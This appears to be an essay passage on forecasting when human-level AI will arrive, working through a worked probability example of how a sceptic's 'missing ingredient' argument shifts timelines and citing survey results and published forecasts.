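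Cognitive scientists might not be better at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, since they know more about people than about engineering. A more useful survey would ask them which abilities a machine would need to reach human level, and ask engineers how soon they could build each one.

### How a missing ingredient should change a date

The two kinds of answer can be combined in a simple calculation. Suppose a sceptic argues that human-level AI requires a way of learning on the job that current systems lack. A forecaster might give the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

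- There is a 0.4 chance that the sceptic is right about the requirement.
- If so, there is a 0.2 chance that engineers meet it and reach human-level AI within ten years.
- If not, the trend gives a 0.7 chance of human-level AI within ten years.

The overall chance is then

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.50

The forecaster would have said 0.7 without the sceptic's argument, so taking it seriously lowers the forecast by 20 percentage points. If the chance of success stays constant from year to year in each case, the trend alone gives even odds after a little under six years, and including the argument extends this to ten.

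Suppose the sceptic makes a better case and the forecaster raises the 0.4 to 0.8, leaving the other numbers unchanged. The chance within ten years falls to 0.30, and the time to reach even odds lengthens to about 22 years. A strong argument about what minds need can therefore change the forecast a lot, even for someone who believes in the trend.

But this argument works only because the forecaster thinks the ingredient would be hard to supply. It lowers the estimate by the chance that the sceptic is right, multiplied by the gap between 0.7 and 0.2. If engineers had a 0.7 chance of success even when they needed the ingredient, there would be no gap, and the forecast would stay at 0.7 however certain the sceptic was. Sceptics have written much less about why engineers couldn't build the missing ingredient than about what machines lack, which they have discussed at length.

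Researchers in the Cybernews poll treated these as separate questions. Two thirds thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Because those figures total more than 100%, at least 18% must have given both answers. Presumably most of that group expect the breakthrough soon.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He allows for later dates partly because AI may need a better form of continuous learning or memory than the makeshift notes it uses now.

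How soon engineers could supply an ingredient depends on the kind of work it takes. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish *grind*, which enough effort and resources will reliably complete, from *insight*, which requires a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well, but Armstrong and colleagues ask how anyone could predict when the Riemann hypothesis, their example of insight, will be solved.

Nobody in 2014 could have predicted that Alpöge and Claude would prove it in 2026, so the example still supports their point. But the proof also suggests that computing power can now achieve some of what used to depend on a person having the right idea. If so, the missing ingredients of human-level AI may be found sooner than the history of the field implies. A new way for machines to learn could still be harder to find than a proof, because no program can immediately check whether it works.

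Forecasters should also use past tests to adjust their numbers. When a machine does something that sceptics thought required a missing ingredient, either the task never required it or training supplied it without anyone designing it in. In the first case the forecaster should lower the 0.4, and in the second raise the 0.2. Hofstadter's loops are an example. Perhaps deep thinking doesn't need them, or perhaps a language model gets something like a loop by reading each word it has just written before choosing the next. Cognitive scientists have good reason to care which explanation is right, but both make an early date more likely.
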